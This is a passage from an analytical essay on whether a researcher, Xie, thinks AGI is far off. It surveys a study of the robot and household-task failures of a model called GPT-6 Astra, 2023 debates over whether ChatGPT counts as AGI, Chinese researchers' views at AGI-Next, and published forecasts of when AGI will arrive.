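The same study shows that a simulation can hide problems real robots face. Allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success on that simulated test, because the model could notice a mistake and try again. A real robot can't always try again, because motors overheated, safety systems stopped the arms, and some dropped objects couldn't be recovered. The model failed all 11 attempts at inserting a plug. On a real humanoid it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one manipulation trial took over an hour.

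The researchers also built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model thinks, and tested household requests like the coffee errand. Asked to make breakfast, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator but stood where the door blocked its other arm from the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. While putting away groceries, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 more seconds, and the egg charred.

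These are a few selected episodes, so they don't show how often such things happen, but they fit the 2023 argument better than the high scores do. GPT-6 Astra knew what breakfast was and what to do with an egg, but it had trouble keeping track of where its body was, what it had left open and how long it was taking. An agent might well learn these things by acting. However, it can't learn to decide quickly in a simulator that pauses for every decision, even if the kitchen looks realistic.

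## How his position compares with others, and whether it has changed

People who doubt AGI can mean at least three different things:

1. Today's AI systems are not AGI.
2. The method behind those systems cannot produce AGI.
3. AGI will not arrive soon.

Anyone who thinks the current method cannot work, or that AGI is decades away, must think we don't have AGI today, but neither view implies the other. A researcher could consider language models a dead end and still expect somebody to find a better method next year. Another could expect the current method to succeed, but only after thirty more years of building chips and data centres.

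*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post drafted shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, limits its claim to today's systems: "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." It suggests memory and continuous learning as missing abilities, but calls them debatable, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Gary Marcus (2025) says he believes AGI is achievable but doesn't think large language models will get us there.

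In June 2023, Xie and colleagues held that existing systems were not AGI and that computer vision was "still far" from having even its own equivalent of GPT. Their claim about method was narrower than Marcus's. They wanted vision researchers to train agents in environments instead of on labelled pictures, but they treated GPT as an example to learn from.

Their paper gives no date for AGI. "Still far" describes how much work remained before vision had its own GPT. A field can progress quickly even when much work remains, as Xie's work on weather forecasting showed. So the paper doesn't support his reputation for thinking that AGI is a long way off, though he may well have said so on Zhihu.

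### The argument over ChatGPT in 2023

The paper's word "spark" echoes *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They also wrote that a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction might be needed. Xie's position is quite close to theirs, but he and his co-authors limited their praise to text and were more definite about the change of method they wanted.

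Researchers who had worked on AGI long before ChatGPT were less impressed. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Ben Goertzel (2023) answered "not much" and thought ChatGPT was missing "the core of cognition". Pei Wang gave a fuller argument in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an essay first published in Chinese after GPT-4's release. Wang belonged to the group that had adopted the name AGI about twenty years earlier, borrowing "general intelligence" from psychology.

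Wang points out that AI researchers have at least five aims. They may want to copy the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, functions such as learning and perceiving, or the principles on which intelligence works. He also finds three reasonable meanings of "general". A general system might solve every problem that people can, solve every problem in some formally defined class, or try to solve any problem it meets, with no guarantee of success. Combining the five aims with the three meanings gives 15 possible definitions of AGI.

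Xie and colleagues define AGI by ability and require it to do whatever people and animals can do. Wang defines it by principles and requires only that the system try, using limited resources and what it has learned. A machine that attempted everything and failed at most of it could be AGI under Wang's definition but not Xie's.

Wang's main objection is that ChatGPT imitates people. In his words, it "does not solve problems, but summarizes people's solutions to problems". He argues that a system that could really reason should do equally well on every topic, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C, whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT often did worse where it had less training data. But this doesn't show that it can't reason, since people can reason and they also do better on familiar topics.

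Wang thought that imitating human language could not produce intelligence, even with extra data from cameras and robots. Xie and colleagues were more confident in learning to predict what a camera will show, as long as the agent's own actions affect the view. But they agree with Wang that an intelligent system should have a goal. For Wang, such a system uses language to complete a task of its own, much as the agent in Xie's example talks to the assistant to buy a coffee.

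Wang also wrote that ChatGPT was "probably not useful for finding solutions to problems beyond the current human consensus". As a prediction about its successors, this has failed, since AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. He could reply that the successors do more than imitate, because developers now also reward them for correct answers. Claims about method are hard to test because developers keep the name "language model" while changing how they train the models. A critic who was right about the 2023 method could still have wrongly predicted what later language models would do.

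Other researchers were undecided. In *UCL汪军呼吁创新* (2023), Wang Jun (汪军), a professor at University College London, asked whether making large models even larger could lead to AGI, and whether their apparent reasoning was only a naive imitation of people. He wanted researchers to do original work as well as reproduce ChatGPT's success.

### What Chinese researchers think is missing

In January 2026, several of the people behind China's leading models spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion.

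Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, listed abilities that people have and models lack: combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception, remembering and continuing to learn, and being aware of themselves. He thought machines might become self-aware, though he acknowledged that other experts disagreed. He expected further gains from scaling but called it the "dumbest way" to make progress. A company that increased its training data from 30 terabytes to 100 might spend one or two billion and gain very little.

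Tang puts the physical world last. In his account, a model must first combine its senses well enough to carry out long tasks on phones and computers. Once it can do a whole job there, it can move on to controlling a robot. Xie and colleagues took the opposite order, starting with an agent that learns to see by moving around. GPT-6 Astra's success with robots it had not specifically trained on is some evidence for Tang's order.

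Huawei, where Xie worked in 2023, takes a view closer to his. Huawei's *Intelligent World 2035*, published in September 2026, calls entering the physical world a necessary path to AGI and says that language, robotics and science need to advance together, according to Zhao Guangli (2026) in *China Science Daily*. The report predicts that the world's yearly use of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, will grow 100,000-fold by 2035. Zhao mentions no date for AGI. Huawei sells the computing and network equipment that such growth would require. Its report also doesn't show what its current or former researchers, including Xie, believe.

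Lin Junyang, who was still leading the technical work on Qwen, also wanted richer environments. He told the conference that agents still acted mostly on computers. An AI may suggest a promising drug, but somebody has to run physical experiments to test it, and he hoped that AI would eventually direct robots to run them. He also said that models could see very fine details in images but had trouble telling left from right.

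Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, saw less need for a new method. He said that AI for businesses kept improving without much radical innovation, as developers scaled up pre-training and then trained the models on real tasks. The panel also discussed autonomous learning, in which a system improves through its own experience. Yao thought this was already happening gradually. For example, the coding tool Cursor retrained its models every few hours on new user data.

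Yao thought the harder problem was imagining what success would look like. If a company announced a system that could teach itself, would the system have to make money by trading, or solve a scientific problem, before people believed the claim? Xie's definition of AGI leaves a similar question open.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, spoke about learning more from each token and handling longer inputs. According to the introduction to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he expects fine-tuning to become obsolete eventually, but Xie and colleagues expected it to become more important for agents.

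The strongest claim comes from Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), who said that the path to AGI has been found, as reported in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* (2026). In February 2026, BAAI had published a paper in *Nature* on handling text, images and video by predicting the next token. This resembles the unification that Xie wanted, but it extends the language-model method to pictures and does not need an agent to act in a world. Even if Huang is right, the path could still be long. Other vision researchers are less sure, and in August 2026 Kataoka and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether visual intelligence could lead to AGI.

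Doubt about AGI may be more common in China than in Silicon Valley. *Topology of "China AI"* is an interview with an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company. The interviewer suggests that few people in China believe in AGI in the sense of superintelligence, and that company leaders use the term partly to gain prestige and government subsidies. The engineer agrees, and can name perhaps one committed believer in the industry, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng.

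These are two people's impressions, but Tang's speech fits them to some extent. He used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that perhaps exceeds people in certain areas, a standard chess programs met long ago.

### Forecasts with dates

No speaker in ChinaTalk's translation says when AGI will arrive, though they make other predictions. Tang was certain that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026. Lin thought it would take at least another year for memory to make an AI feel like a real person. He also gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

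A document that was on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR) by October 2024 does give a date for AGI. Two Western organisations published forecasts in 2026. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, released its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

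| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua AIR | AGI | Within 15 to 20 years, or about 2039 to 2044 if counted from 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century |

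The Tsinghua document puts a date on AGI even though it also calls for new algorithms, including world models (which predict how a situation will develop). It says the dominant designs of today's AI could be overturned within five years.

None of the Western milestones quite matches Xie's AGI. An AI could beat professionals at every desk job and still be unable to fetch a cup of coffee. But the Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much higher than ordinary human ability, because very few people could match a 90th-percentile professional in several occupations.

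But differences in definition don't explain most of the gap between the forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks sounds at least as hard as beating good professionals at desk jobs, yet the AI Futures Project thinks it could well happen about twenty years earlier. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, several months before that estimate.

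Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

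Todd's findings are a good reason to be wary of the superforecasters' date of 2047. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because they cover short-term predictions about things like test results and company revenue. Forecasters could underestimate all of those and still be right that some other ability will take a long time.

### Whether Xie has changed his mind

Between 2021 and 2023, Xie and his co-authors changed their proposal for advancing vision from compressing photographs to acting in an environment. They thought vision had a long way to go on both occasions.

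The searches for his Zhihu posts found neither the posts nor any other statement by him about AGI from after June 2023. If he has written about it since, he may well have done so on Zhihu, which the engineer in *Topology of "China AI"* calls the only remaining venue for technical discussion in China. It is therefore unclear whether his view of AGI has changed. The subjects of his later papers don't resolve this, because a researcher can take up a new topic without changing their mind about when AGI will arrive.

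Other forecasters have changed their views. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of the update's authors thought this would probably happen in 2027. If people who study AI timelines closely can change their forecasts that much, a paper from June 2023 is a poor guide to what Xie expects now.
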